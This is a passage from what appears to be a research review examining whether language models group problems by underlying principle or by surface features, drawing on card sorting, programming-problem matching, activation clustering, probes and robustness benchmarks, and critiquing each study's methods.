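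The energy category is the best evidence for this conclusion. It includes rotational energy, so GPT-5 apparently didn't group questions just because they involved something spinning, as novices did in 1981 with problems about a flywheel and a merry-go-round.

Most of the other categories can't show whether GPT-5 sorted by surface features or by principle. Optics, circuits and fluids are textbook chapters in which the two coincide. A question about a lens looks like optics and needs optics to solve it, so a student who sorted by subject matter would produce much the same groups. Only forces, energy and momentum, with 14 questions in total, are principles that apply to many kinds of object, and even these categories don't extend across chapters. GPT-5 put energy stored in capacitors under circuits, and no category contains questions from both exams, although each exam has its own category for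 waves.

Kortemeyer's rule favours sorting problems by chapter. Mason and Singh point out that an expert may well put energy-conservation problems from different contexts into one category. If those problems came from both mechanics and electricity, the rule would count the category as bad.

The design has other limitations. Kortemeyer reports only one sort, although he ran a questionnaire about attitudes to physics five times, and he gives no results from students or physicists on the same questions. GPT-5 answered 52 of the 60 questions correctly when he asked it to solve them, so it may have worked out solutions before sorting, which the participants in the 1981 study couldn't do because they had no pencil and paper. Its training data very probably included descriptions of that study and how the experts sorted, and the wording of the instruction could have led it to draw on them.

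### Cards that would separate principle from chapter

A better set would cross principles with settings, as Wolf and colleagues, including Kortemeyer himself, recommend for human sorters. For GPT-5, the settings would have to come from different chapters. Six such cards might look like this:

| | Ramp | Charged plates | Tank of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conservation of energy** | A block slides from rest down a frictionless ramp; find its speed at the bottom | A proton starts from rest at one plate; find its speed at the other | Water escapes through a small hole near the bottom; find its speed |
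| **Balance of forces** | A rope holds a block still on the ramp; find the tension | A charged oil drop hovers between the plates; find its charge | A rope ties a float to the bottom; find the tension |

If problem cards are laid out in a grid with two principles as rows and three chapters as columns, sorting by principle groups the cards by row, and sorting by chapter groups them by column. A full set might have four principles and four settings, with one card for each combination. Of the 120 possible pairs of cards, 24 would share only a principle and 24 only a setting. A random sort would put both kinds of pair together equally often, so any difference would show which feature the model was using.

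The cards would have to be new, and the model would have to sort them many times in different orders. Physicists and students should sort them too, so that the model's sorts can be compared with theirs instead of with Kortemeyer's rule. It is harder to control for what the model has read about experts. One way is to avoid mentioning sorting, show the model a single problem, and ask which of several others has the most similar solution.

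### Matching programming problems by method

Li and Mooney's *AlgoSimBench* contains 402 multiple-choice questions about programming contest problems. Each question has a reference problem and four options. The right option has exactly the same expert algorithm labels as the reference problem, but is worded as differently as possible. The three wrong options share none of the reference problem's labels, but have the most similar wording.

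In one question, the reference problem is about friends who live along a number line. Each may move one house left or right or stay put, and the task is to find the smallest and largest number of houses they could occupy. One wrong option is also about friends on a line, but the task is to find how soon they can all meet, which is solved with a binary search. The right option is a game about coloured ribbons for cats. It shares the reference problem's labels, which describe a greedy method (taking the best immediate step each time).

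Eight standard programs for measuring text similarity chose correctly only 7% to 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the wrong options work as lures. The language models did better. The table shows their accuracy when they compared the problem statements, solutions they had drafted in plain English, or correct solutions written by people.

| Model | Statements | Own drafts | Human solutions |
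|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 65.9% | 74.4% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 63.7% | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning on) | 47.5% | 58.2% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 53.2% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.9% | 26.4% | 29.6% |

Drafts improved the results, although a draft contains only what the model could have worked out from the statement. GPT-4o could evidently find relevant features of the method when it tried to solve a problem, but often didn't use them when it compared two statements. Even o3-mini, which could have sketched solutions in its reasoning anyway, gained 8.5 points.

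The best models still missed more than a quarter of the questions when they had correct solutions to compare. Some of the answers counted as correct may be debatable. "Greedy" covers a very broad range of methods, and the problems about friends and ribbons have little else in common. The published prompt also describes the correct match as the problem with the "most similar topic, algorithmic tricks and ideas", and models could take "topic" to mean the story. The 66% score therefore probably understates how often o3-mini identifies the method a problem needs, but GPT-4o's 41.5% is hard to reconcile with expert sorting.

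### Skill labels in mathematics

In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 label 7,500 training problems from the MATH dataset by the skill each required. GPT-4 produced about 5,000 different labels, too many to be useful, so the researchers had it merge them into 117 broader ones and relabel the problems.

For each new problem, GPT-4 picked one of the 117 skills, received solved examples labeled with that skill, and then attempted the problem. The table shows its accuracy on the MATH test problems with different ways of choosing the examples.

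| Worked examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard set | 42.2% |
| Same broad topic, such as algebra or geometry | 50.3% |
| Same skill label | 53.9% |

The gain over the standard set is 11.7 points, but matching the topic alone gave about 8 of those points. The remaining 3.6 points are too large to be chance with 5,000 test problems, so the finer labels added something useful. On the easier GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.3%, a difference that could be chance.

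The labels vary in quality. One problem asks for the radius of the circle inscribed in a triangle whose area equals its perimeter. The area is half the perimeter times the radius, so the radius is 2. GPT-4 first labelled the skill as understanding triangle properties and calculating a circle's radius, and the merged label was "understanding_of_triangles", which names an object, much like the "inclined planes" of the 1981 novices. The GSM8K list also has separate labels for "multiplication_and_addition" and "addition_and_multiplication".

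Didolkar and colleagues see the gain as evidence that GPT-4 has knowledge of its own skills. But GPT-4's labels also helped a weaker model, Mixtral 8x7B, raising its accuracy from 26.1% with topic labels to 28.4%. The labels are therefore useful for finding relevant examples, whether or not GPT-4 relies on the same categories when it solves a problem unaided.

### Graph colouring hidden in logical formulas

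In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), a model named a problem type without being asked, whereas GPT-4 had a list of skills to choose from. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave models sets of logical formulas and asked for a proof, which a program then checked. Of the 300 problems, 70 were graph-colouring problems in disguise. Graph colouring means colouring a set of points so that no two joined by a line have the same colour.

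A triangle with corners P, Q and R and only two available colours illustrates how the disguise works. Each letter-number pair in the table stands for one statement. For example, A1 means "P is red".

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| P | A1 | A2 |
| Q | A3 | A4 |
| R | A5 | A6 |

Nine formulas then express the whole problem:

- Every corner has a colour: A1 or A2; A3 or A4; A5 or A6.
- No two corners are both red: not both A1 and A3; not both A1 and A5; not both A3 and A5.
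- No two corners are both blue: not both A2 and A4; not both A2 and A6; not both A4 and A6.

A solver that receives only the formulas may still work out that they describe colouring a triangle. The contradiction is then obvious, because three corners that are all joined need three colours. The solver can also derive the contradiction from the formulas alone. If A1 is true, A3 and A5 must be false, so A4 and A6 must both be true, which contradicts the last formula. Starting from A2 leads to a similar contradiction.

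The test problems used three colours and random graphs, usually with no more than ten points. Arkoudas and Batzoglou rewrote many of the formulas in less regular forms. In more than a dozen of the 70, Gemini 3.1 Pro explicitly identified the formulas as graph colouring. In one case it interpreted A13, A14 and A15 as one point in each of three colours. It then found four points all joined to one another, so three colours weren't enough, and used this to plan its proof.

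Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish between retrieving memorised content and reconstructing structure. Repeating a famous proof from the training data is retrieval, and it is little evidence of how a model reasons. A model reconstructs a problem when it finds regularities in unfamiliar formulas, hypothesises what kind of object could have produced them and maps each formula back to that object. This still relies on knowledge of graph colouring, but mathematicians also rely on prior knowledge when they recognise a familiar argument in an unfamiliar form, which people call insight.

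The distinction fits this example well. The graph was random, so Gemini 3.1 Pro can't have remembered which four points were joined. But its first clue may have been more superficial. Textbooks often encode graph colouring this way, with a group of consecutively numbered statements for each point. QwQ-32B may have identified Blocksworld from similar traces of a familiar puzzle. Arkoudas and Batzoglou accept that such traces survive the translation into logic. Renumbering the statements at random would remove the numbering clue.

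"More than a dozen" also counts only explicit remarks, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have recognised the problem type in other cases without saying so. The count alone doesn't show that naming the type made a correct proof more likely.

#### Structure that depends on counting

Some problem types have fewer surface features that reveal the type. In another family, a graph has points on the left and right, and the solver must select some of the lines between them. At least half of the lines at each left point must be selected, rounded up, and at most half at each right point, rounded down. In a small published example, these rules require at least four selected lines in total across the four left points, but at most three across the three right points. Anyone who recognises the type can compare these totals and see that no selection works.

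The formulas contain no numbers, only small constraints such as "this line or that one". Every model solved fewer than 40% of the problems in this family, although Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 72% of the 300 problems overall. Arkoudas and Batzoglou infer that the models can recover structure from local patterns but struggle when the structure depends on a total. Poor recognition could explain the low scores, but a model that recognized the counting argument might still fail to express it. The language has no way to count, so expressing the argument takes many more steps than comparing two numbers.

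### Naming a type and using it

A model's ability to name a problem's type can differ from its ability to solve the problem, because it can learn the two separately. Textbook chapters and website tags put names next to problems, so a model can learn which words go with which name. To solve a problem, it must also work out which quantity plays which part in the method and follow the method through many steps. Didolkar and colleagues describe one failure in which GPT-4 chose a suitable counting method but got the number of diagonals in a hexagon wrong.

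Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, measured how much an explanation of the solution method changes models' results on programming contest problems. They gave 19 models 83 problems under three conditions: with no explanation, with one the model had written beforehand, and with one written by an expert. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

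| Model | No explanation | Own explanation | Expert's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.6% | 13.3% |
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

Having models write down a method first made no difference on average. Giving them experts' explanations of the right method helped a lot, but the average model still failed 62% of the problems. These explanations also include key observations and suitable ways to store the data, so the name of a type alone would presumably help less. Some of the remaining failures may come from misunderstanding the explanation rather than from writing faulty code.

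A wrong label can also do harm. DeepSeek-R1 treated a problem about chains of slides as one about Eulerian graphs, in which every point has as many lines coming in as going out. The problem didn't include this condition, and adding it ruled out valid solutions. This false recognition happened while the model was choosing a method, before it had written any code.

Models can also fail to apply other kinds of concepts that they describe correctly. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it misjudged about 27% of examples in yes-or-no questions, where guessing would misjudge 50%. It also failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. For example,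 GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then identified them as not rhyming. Most of these models are from 2024, but DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among them, did no better overall than the others.

Newer models make a similar error within proofs. GPT-5.2 once concluded A15 from "A16 or A15", which doesn't follow, since A16 alone could be true. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one faulty step from each of the logically flawed proofs by nine leading models and asked the model that wrote it whether the step was valid. The models rejected every step and gave correct counterexamples. The test covered single steps, not problem types, but it shows that a model can make a correct judgement when asked and fail to apply it in the middle of a long task.

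A model may also reach the answer by a longer route, without using a principle. *PhySense* (2025) collects more than 380 physics problems that experts find straightforward because applying a principle at the start removes most of the work. It reports that language models tend to miss these shortcuts and reason at length instead. A right answer reached this way is weak evidence that the model recognized the problem type, as with the planning domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved without ever naming them.

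A researcher could test whether a label guides the solution by having a model name the type of each problem, then supplying the correct label on some attempts and a plausible wrong one on others. If the wrong label changes the model's method, the label has some influence on the solution. If the model uses the same method whatever the label, its ability to name problem types gives little evidence of how it solves them.

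## What models' internal activity groups together

The label a model gives a problem may have little to do with how the model solves it, so some researchers study the model's internal activity instead. A language model processes text through a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, every token has a list of often thousands of numbers, called activations, which later layers build on. If a model treats two problems that look different as the same type, they might produce similar activations.

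In clustering, a program sorts lists of activations into groups of similar ones without being told what they stand for, roughly like card sorting. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations to predict a property of a problem, such as which arithmetic operation it needs. If a probe works on new problems, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it when it answers.

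### Clusters of worked solutions

*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's activity groups mathematics problems by topic, such as geometry, or by approach, such as checking every case. The study tested eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 3,800 problems from five collections, including GSM8K and MATH.

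Each model first wrote a solution. The researchers then ran the problem and solution back through the model and recorded each component's activity, averaged over the solution. They also multiplied this activity by the component's gradient, which measures how strongly small changes to the component would affect the probability of the text. Together these numbers form the solution's "signature". A clustering program sorted the signatures separately for each model and collection, which gave 40 groupings with 225 clusters in total.

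Every grouping was more compact than 200 random groupings with clusters of the same sizes. This test is easy to pass, because the program looks for compact clusters and will usually find groupings more compact than random ones even in data with no natural groups.

The main evidence comes from two judge models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. They read the five solutions closest to the centre of each cluster and tried to name a specific approach that at least four of them shared. Claude found one in 82.2% of the clusters and GPT-5.4 in 77.3%. When the judges read sets of five solutions drawn at random from the other clusters in the same grouping, Claude found a shared approach in 6.2% of the sets and GPT-5.4 in 11.2%.

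The label "approach" can fit loosely, as two published clusters show. One cluster's shared approach is described as calculating several quantities in turn and then combining them, but one of its five problems requires no combining. In that problem, DeShawn makes 12 free throws, Kayla makes 50% more, and Annieka makes 4 fewer than Kayla. The answer is just Annieka's number, 14. The other cluster mixes precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory, and its shared approach is described as writing equations and eliminating variables. One of its problems is to find the smallest n for which the reciprocals of all the nonzero digits in the numbers from 1 to 10ⁿ add up to a whole number. The solution counts how often each digit occurs and then checks divisibility, without eliminating any variables. Both clusters could still pass, since only four of the five solutions have to fit.

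Goudarzi and colleagues also clustered the same solutions by their wording. They called a cluster topic-pure if more than 70% of its problems came from one topic.

| | Clusters of solution text | Clusters of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-pure clusters | 81.8% | 36.9% |
| Agreement with topic labels (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Coherent by approach, according to the judges | No result | 77–82% |

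The activations follow topic less closely than the text does. The 36.9% figure understates the gap, because GSM8K has only one topic label, so all 43 of its clusters automatically count as topic-pure. Without them, the figure for activations is 22%.

A low match with topics doesn't show that the clusters follow approach, however, because clusters based on length or difficulty would also mix topics. In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) clustered a small model's activations on another mathematics collection. The clusters' agreement with the topic labels was only 0.04, but many still centred on subjects such as limits, combinatorics or integration. The clusters also differed in difficulty and solution length, and one consisted largely of easy algebra problems with short solutions. These patterns partly reflect the method, because the clustering also used some text statistics,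 including length.

The empty cell in the table is therefore the most important one. Five solutions that are similar in almost any respect will probably share a method more often than five chosen at random. If the judges found the text clusters equally coherent, we would learn nothing special about the models' internal activity from their verdict on the activation clusters.

### Asking for a different approach

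In a second experiment, Goudarzi and colleagues varied the solution method while keeping the problem the same. They took 50 problems and wrote two paraphrases of each, along with a total of 130 prompts that asked for particular approaches. If the signatures reflect approach, a solution should move to a different cluster when the prompt asks for another method, but not when the problem is only paraphrased.

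The shift rate is hard to compare with the share of paraphrases that move because the two are scored differently. A problem counts as shifted if its approach prompts fall in at least two clusters, so one prompt in a different cluster from the rest is enough. Each paraphrase is scored separately, by whether it stays in the original problem's cluster. The shift rate would therefore usually be higher even if the requested approach had no effect.

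We can estimate how much higher. Suppose that two approach prompts for the same problem land in different clusters with probability d, the same as for a paraphrase and its original. The chance of a shift is then d with two prompts and at most 1.5d with three, because whenever the three don't all land in the same cluster, at least two of the three pairs are split. In general, the upper limit is d times half the number of prompts, which averages 1.3d here.

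A harsher assumption is that each approach prompt independently falls outside the original's cluster with probability d, and that no two of these outlying prompts share a cluster. The chance of a shift with m prompts is then 1 − (1 − d)ᵐ. The second estimate in the table uses this formula and assumes that 20 problems had two prompts and 30 had three.

| Model | Paraphrases that moved | Shift from noise, first estimate | Shift from noise, second estimate | Observed shift |
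|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28% | 36% | 57% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16% | 21% | 36% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 22% | 29% | 47% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 24% | 31% | 51% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 39% | 60% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 28% | 36% | 57% | 78% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 18% | 23% | 40% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52% | 68% | 84% | 96% |

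All eight models shifted more than either estimate predicts, so the requested approach seems to affect the signatures. The size of the effect is much less certain. For the smallest Qwen model, the observed rate is only 7 points above the second estimate, which is about one standard error with 50 problems, but noise can't plausibly explain the result for Ministral-8B.

The three DeepSeek models are distilled, meaning they learned from reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. They shifted in 77% of cases on average, compared with 63% for the instruction-tuned Qwen models of the same sizes. But their paraphrases also moved more often (27% compared with 22%). Measured above the noise estimates, the distilled models' advantage shrinks to 5 to 7 points, which could be chance. The two Mistral models, which aren't distilled, shifted the most, so these results don't show that reasoning training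 makes a model's activity follow approach more closely.

A different method also produces a different text, perhaps with more equations or fewer words, and a signature might reflect those features rather than the method. The shift rate only shows that solutions to one problem moved apart. A better test would be whether different problems end up in the same cluster when the model solves them by the same requested method.

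A more basic problem with using these signatures to study recognition is that they come from the solution, after the model has chosen its method. That choice could have depended on a familiar phrase or on the relations in the problem. If the model wrote the same solution either way, the signatures would probably be nearly identical. The physicists in the 1981 study sorted problems without solving them, so activations from the end of the question, before the model has written anything, would be a closer counterpart to their task.

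### Before the solution is written

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, a conventional model with 80 layers, answer grade-school word problems without writing any steps. The problems came from the templates of Mirzadeh and colleagues. For 1,200 problems that the model solved, they then used probes to test what its activations contained just before the answer.

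In the early layers, a probe could identify names and objects from a word problem's story with up to 78% accuracy. By layer 22 this had fallen to 53%, close to chance, but information about the operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division) remained. The numbers from the problem became detectable at layer 40, and the final answer became detectable later. The model therefore seems to discard the story's details before it calculates, as an expert would.

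To find out when the model selects which operations to use, Qu and Gomes used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. They paired each problem with a version that needed one more operation, and added a clause that required no calculation to the simpler problem to make them the same length. This time they let the model write out its reasoning. When they copied the simpler question's activations into the harder one's run before layer 22, the harder question's correct answer became as unlikely as when the model was given the simpler question. By layer 36, the same change had only 21% of that effect. Most of the information needed from the question had evidently passed to later tokens by then.

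These results describe correct solutions to easy problems, and the probes examined only one position in the text. Activations elsewhere, such as those for the question, may still encode names. Identifying which operations a problem needs is also a less demanding form of recognition than seeing that a ramp problem and a spring problem are both solved with conservation of energy.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, crossed surface features with structure more fully. They had GPT-5 rewrite 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps for 20 topics, such as weather and sports, in four languages. They then ran the arguments through small open models. The table shows how similar Qwen3 0.6B's activations were for arguments with the same logic, topic or language.

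| What the researchers compared | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at each step | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Change in activations from one step to the next | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| How sharply the path through the steps bends | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The activations mostly reflected language, but the changes between steps followed the logic. Five other models with up to 8 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues infer that the models have learned logical structure beyond the surface of the text.

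All versions of an argument follow one template, so their matching steps probably have similar lengths and connecting words, such as "if" and "therefore", which could explain the similarity more simply. Shuffling the steps reduced the similarity for shared logic to 0.02 on both of the last two measures, but it would also have broken up any such match in wording. The researchers didn't test whether models with more similar paths reason more accurately.

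Another experiment suggests that models group problems by surface features. *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (2026) found that when Qwen3-32B read the same logic-circuit problems in 15 formats, its activations formed a separate cluster for each format in all five layers sampled. The paper presents this as evidence that the model has no single notion of a logic circuit. But the activations in the study by Zhou and colleagues also grouped by surface features until the researchers looked at the changes between steps. Format can dominate the overall similarity between activations while a smaller part of the activity still represents the problem's structure.

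### Where small rewordings cause errors

Researchers can also use activation patching to look for the source of a failure. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made 677 pairs of GSM8K problems in which one version had either new names or differently written numbers, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". They counted a flip whenever a model solved the original but failed the reworded version. The table also shows how many failures they could reverse.

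| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number formats | Reversed by patching | Reversed by best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

The flip rates were 45.1% for Mistral, 33.5% for Llama and 28.8% for Qwen. The denominator is all pairs, including those whose original the model got wrong, so these rates aren't the share of solved problems that the model lost. Han and colleagues don't report how many answers changed from wrong to right, so the drop in accuracy is unknown. Mirzadeh and colleagues found almost no drop in accuracy from new names, which could happen even with many flips if about as many answers changed from wrong to right.

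Mistral's drop of 63.1 percentage points is hard to explain as a failure of reasoning. Even if the model had solved 80% of the original problems, it would have lost nearly four fifths of them because of changes in wording like "5 dollars". One possible cause is the scoring. If the new wording led the model to write "18 dollars" where the answer key has "18", a strict checker might mark a correct answer wrong.

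To see where the versions diverged, the researchers converted each layer's activations into the next token the model would have predicted from them. The predictions for the two versions first differed about two layers earlier when the answer flipped than when it didn't. In Mistral, which has 32 layers, the averages were layer 9.1 and layer 11.6. The difference is statistically significant, but given one problem that flipped and one that didn't, guessing that the one with the earlier divergence had flipped would be right only 54% to 61% of the time, depending on the model.

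Patching activations from the original question into a single layer reversed most of the sampled failures in Llama but almost none in Mistral or Qwen. Han and colleagues conclude that Llama's failures arise in specific places, while those in the other two models are spread through the network. However, restoring the activations of all the changed words in the first layers should nearly restore the original question, so success in 0 of 60 cases is surprising. "$5" and "5 dollars" may also contain different numbers of tokens, so some activations could have ended up in the wrong positions. If so, the contrast between the models might come partly from how each one splits text into tokens.

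Switching components off gives another reason to doubt that the failures come from a fault in one place. In Qwen, disabling one part of a single layer reversed 29 of the 60 failures, although restoring the original activations reversed none. An answer that becomes correct when part of the network is disabled was probably close to a tipping point, where many small disturbances could change it.

The repairs fixed few failures. One method added the average difference between the activations for original and reworded problems, and another retrained a few layers. At best, they fixed 27 of Llama's 222 failures. Directly editing Qwen's weights made its results slightly worse and often produced garbled answers. Without a comparison with random changes of the same size, it isn't clear that even the successful repairs corrected a specific fault.

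### Parallels that probes detect and prompts miss

A model's activations can contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with prompts on rhetorical parallels between phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "strength might be weakened" and "health might be wounded". It also compares them on parallels between stories that illustrate the same proverb.

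In one story about hindsight, a new chief executive bids for a small company and later discovers that it will cost a fortune. A true parallel is about someone who burned a turkey by using too much oil. A decoy is about another new chief executive, who realises in advance that changing a laptop's microchip will require a whole new design. A solver that relies on surface features would choose the decoy.

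The task is to rank candidates by how well they match a given phrase or story. The scores below are close to 1 when the true matches rank first.

| Method | Sermons | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Prompting the same model | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Prompting GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Prompting Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

McGovern and colleagues interpret the first column as a gap between what the small model encodes and what it can do when prompted. But the probe may have succeeded largely by detecting which phrases were close together. Parallel phrases usually are close together in a sermon, and a method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, higher than the probe. The probe's activations came from whole sermons, so they probably carried information about position. The prompted model couldn't use this information because the prompts deliberately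 listed the candidates in random order.

The stories have no such shortcut, and on them the probe did no better than prompting. Its score may not reflect even weak knowledge of the parallels. When prompted, the Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters rated a true match above a false one only 49% and 45% of the time, no better than guessing. Guessing therefore seems to produce a score of about 0.35 on these lists. If the probe's lists had a similar share of true matches, the probe also did little better than guessing.

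GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the same stories, so the stories do contain parallels that a model can detect. The probes covered only Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, and a probe's failure in a small model is no evidence about what a much stronger model's activations contain.

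## Effects of scale and reasoning training

Two language models often differ in size, training data, age and maker at once. To isolate the effect of size or reasoning training, researchers need models from one family at several sizes, or the same model with and without reasoning training. Even then, the results can mislead if the models' original scores are very different. On the Putnam problems of Hao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more points on kernel rewrites than two weaker models did, but a smaller share of its original score.

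### Drops from different starting points

The table shows what would happen to a weak, a middling and a strong model if rewriting a problem halved the odds of success for each.

| Original accuracy | Accuracy on variants | Accuracy drop | Relative loss | Growth in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 points | 47% | 5% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 points | 33% | 33% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 points | 5% | 90% |

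The weak model loses few accuracy points because its original score is low. The strong model also loses few, because most of the problems are so easy for it that it still solves them at reduced odds. Relative loss, the accuracy drop divided by the original accuracy, corrects for the weak model's low score but makes the strong model look almost unaffected. Counting failures makes the strong model look heavily affected, since its failures nearly double. The safest comparison is between models that start from similar scores.

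Like the accuracy drop, relative loss is less affected by random variation between runs than the loss rate is.

### Models of one family at different sizes

*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) tested 34 models on 130 high-school competition problems and four rewrites of each. The rewrites change the names, setting and variables but keep the numbers and the answer. The researchers had two language models write the rewrites and checked the results by hand.

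In one original problem, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same whether Denali took on 4x additional dogs or took over x of Nate's. This gives (16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x), so x is 5. One rewrite replaces the ratio of pay with the ratio of Alice's 16 first editions to Bob's 12 signed copies. But if Bob gives Alice y signed copies, she doesn't gain any first editions, so the problem read literally becomes (16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y). The answer is then 8, but the answer key still gives 5.

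The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A minus sign means that the model did better on the rewrites.

| Qwen3 model | Original | Rewrites | Accuracy drop | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 34.5% | 37.7% | −3.2 points | −9% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.2% | 56.9% | 2.2 points | 4% |
| 4 billion | 82.3% | 77.1% | 5.2 points | 6% |
| 8 billion | 77.6% | 79.4% | −1.8 points | −2% |
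| 14 billion | 86.1% | 84.4% | 1.7 points | 2% |
| 32 billion | 89.2% | 84.8% | 4.4 points | 5% |

Larger models solved more problems in both forms, but neither measure of loss fell steadily with size. Most of the differences are small enough to be noise. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each of a fifth of the problems and always gave the same result on the rest, its drop would have a margin of error of about 4 points from chance alone.

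Of the 34 models, 28 did worse on the rewrites, which is too many to be chance if the models' results are independent. However, every model received the same rewrites, so a few faulty rewrites would lower most of the scores. Kirtane and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, with diminishing returns beyond about 30 billion parameters. The largest drops, 11.5 and 9.6 points, were in two models with about 1.5 billion parameters, but the Qwen3 results show that small models don't always have large drops.

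#### New numbers

Model size has a clearer effect when the numbers change. *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, by Hong, Wu and colleagues, presents RV-Bench, which uses 115 problems from MATH and 115 from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. The researchers turned the LeetCode problems into mathematics questions. For each of the 230 problems, they then wrote a short program that fills in random numbers and calculates the answer, and used it to produce five variants.

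| Qwen2.5 model | MATH, original | MATH, new numbers | Loss | LeetCode, original | LeetCode, new numbers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 82.6% | 67.7% | 15.0 points (18%) | 43.5% | 37.0% | 6.4 points (15%) |
| 7 billion | 81.7% | 71.7% | 10.1 points (12%) | 53.9% | 46.8% | 7.1 points (13%) |
| 32 billion | 90.4% | 80.0% | 10.4 points (12%) | 69.6% | 55.5% | 14.1 points (20%) |
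| 72 billion | 87.8% | 81.0% | 6.8 points (8%) | 66.1% | 58.4% | 7.7 points (12%) |

On MATH, the largest model lost less than half as much as the smallest by either measure. The two smallest models had nearly the same original score, so their starting scores don't explain the difference in their losses. Four of Meta's Llama models show the same trend on MATH, with relative losses falling from 27% at 3 billion parameters to between 11% and 14% at 70 billion. Neither family shows a steady trend on the LeetCode problems.

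Better arithmetic could explain part of the trend. In one MATH problem, the shorter sides of a right triangle are 10 and 24, so the longest side is 26 and the answer is 5/13. In two of the printed variants, the shorter sides are 16 and 10, and 6 and 21, so the longest side isn't a whole number. Hong and colleagues controlled the difficulty by hand and report no significant increase in calculation errors. But their scoring requires an exact match with the expected answer, so a model that chooses the right method but rounds the last digit differently is marked wrong.

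Kirtane and colleagues also ran newer models on the grade-school templates of Mirzadeh and colleagues, including the versions that add two conditions to each problem.

| Model | Ordinary GSM8K | New names and numbers | Two added conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.0% | 72.1% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.8% | 87.5% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.0% | 91.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.7% | 91.5% | 87.9% |
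| Qwen3-14B | 96.3% | 93.9% | 89.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 89.2% | 86.5% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 88.6% | 91.5% | 85.3% |
| Phi-4 | 95.1% | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.7% | 90.3% | 91.1% |

Every Qwen3 model scored 2 to 4 points lower when the problems had new names and numbers. This drop may not be real, because the first column covers the whole GSM8K test set, while the templates come from only 100 of its questions, which may be harder than average. Adding two conditions lowered the smallest model's score by a further 39 points and the largest model's by about 5. Within this family, size therefore helped much more with longer problems than with new names and numbers.

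#### Typing errors and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) separated paraphrases from damage to individual words, such as typing errors and misplaced spaces. On six multiple-choice tests, the worst paraphrase lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 models by 1.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 0.5 points at 32 billion. The worst damage to words lowered it by 9.3 and 7.5 points respectively. Choosing the worst of several versions exaggerates both drops.

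Typing errors are surface features, but they mainly test whether a model can still read the words, because a misspelled word can break into unusual tokens. A drop in performance caused by typing errors is therefore weak evidence that a model fails to recognise problem types.

### The same model with and without reasoning training

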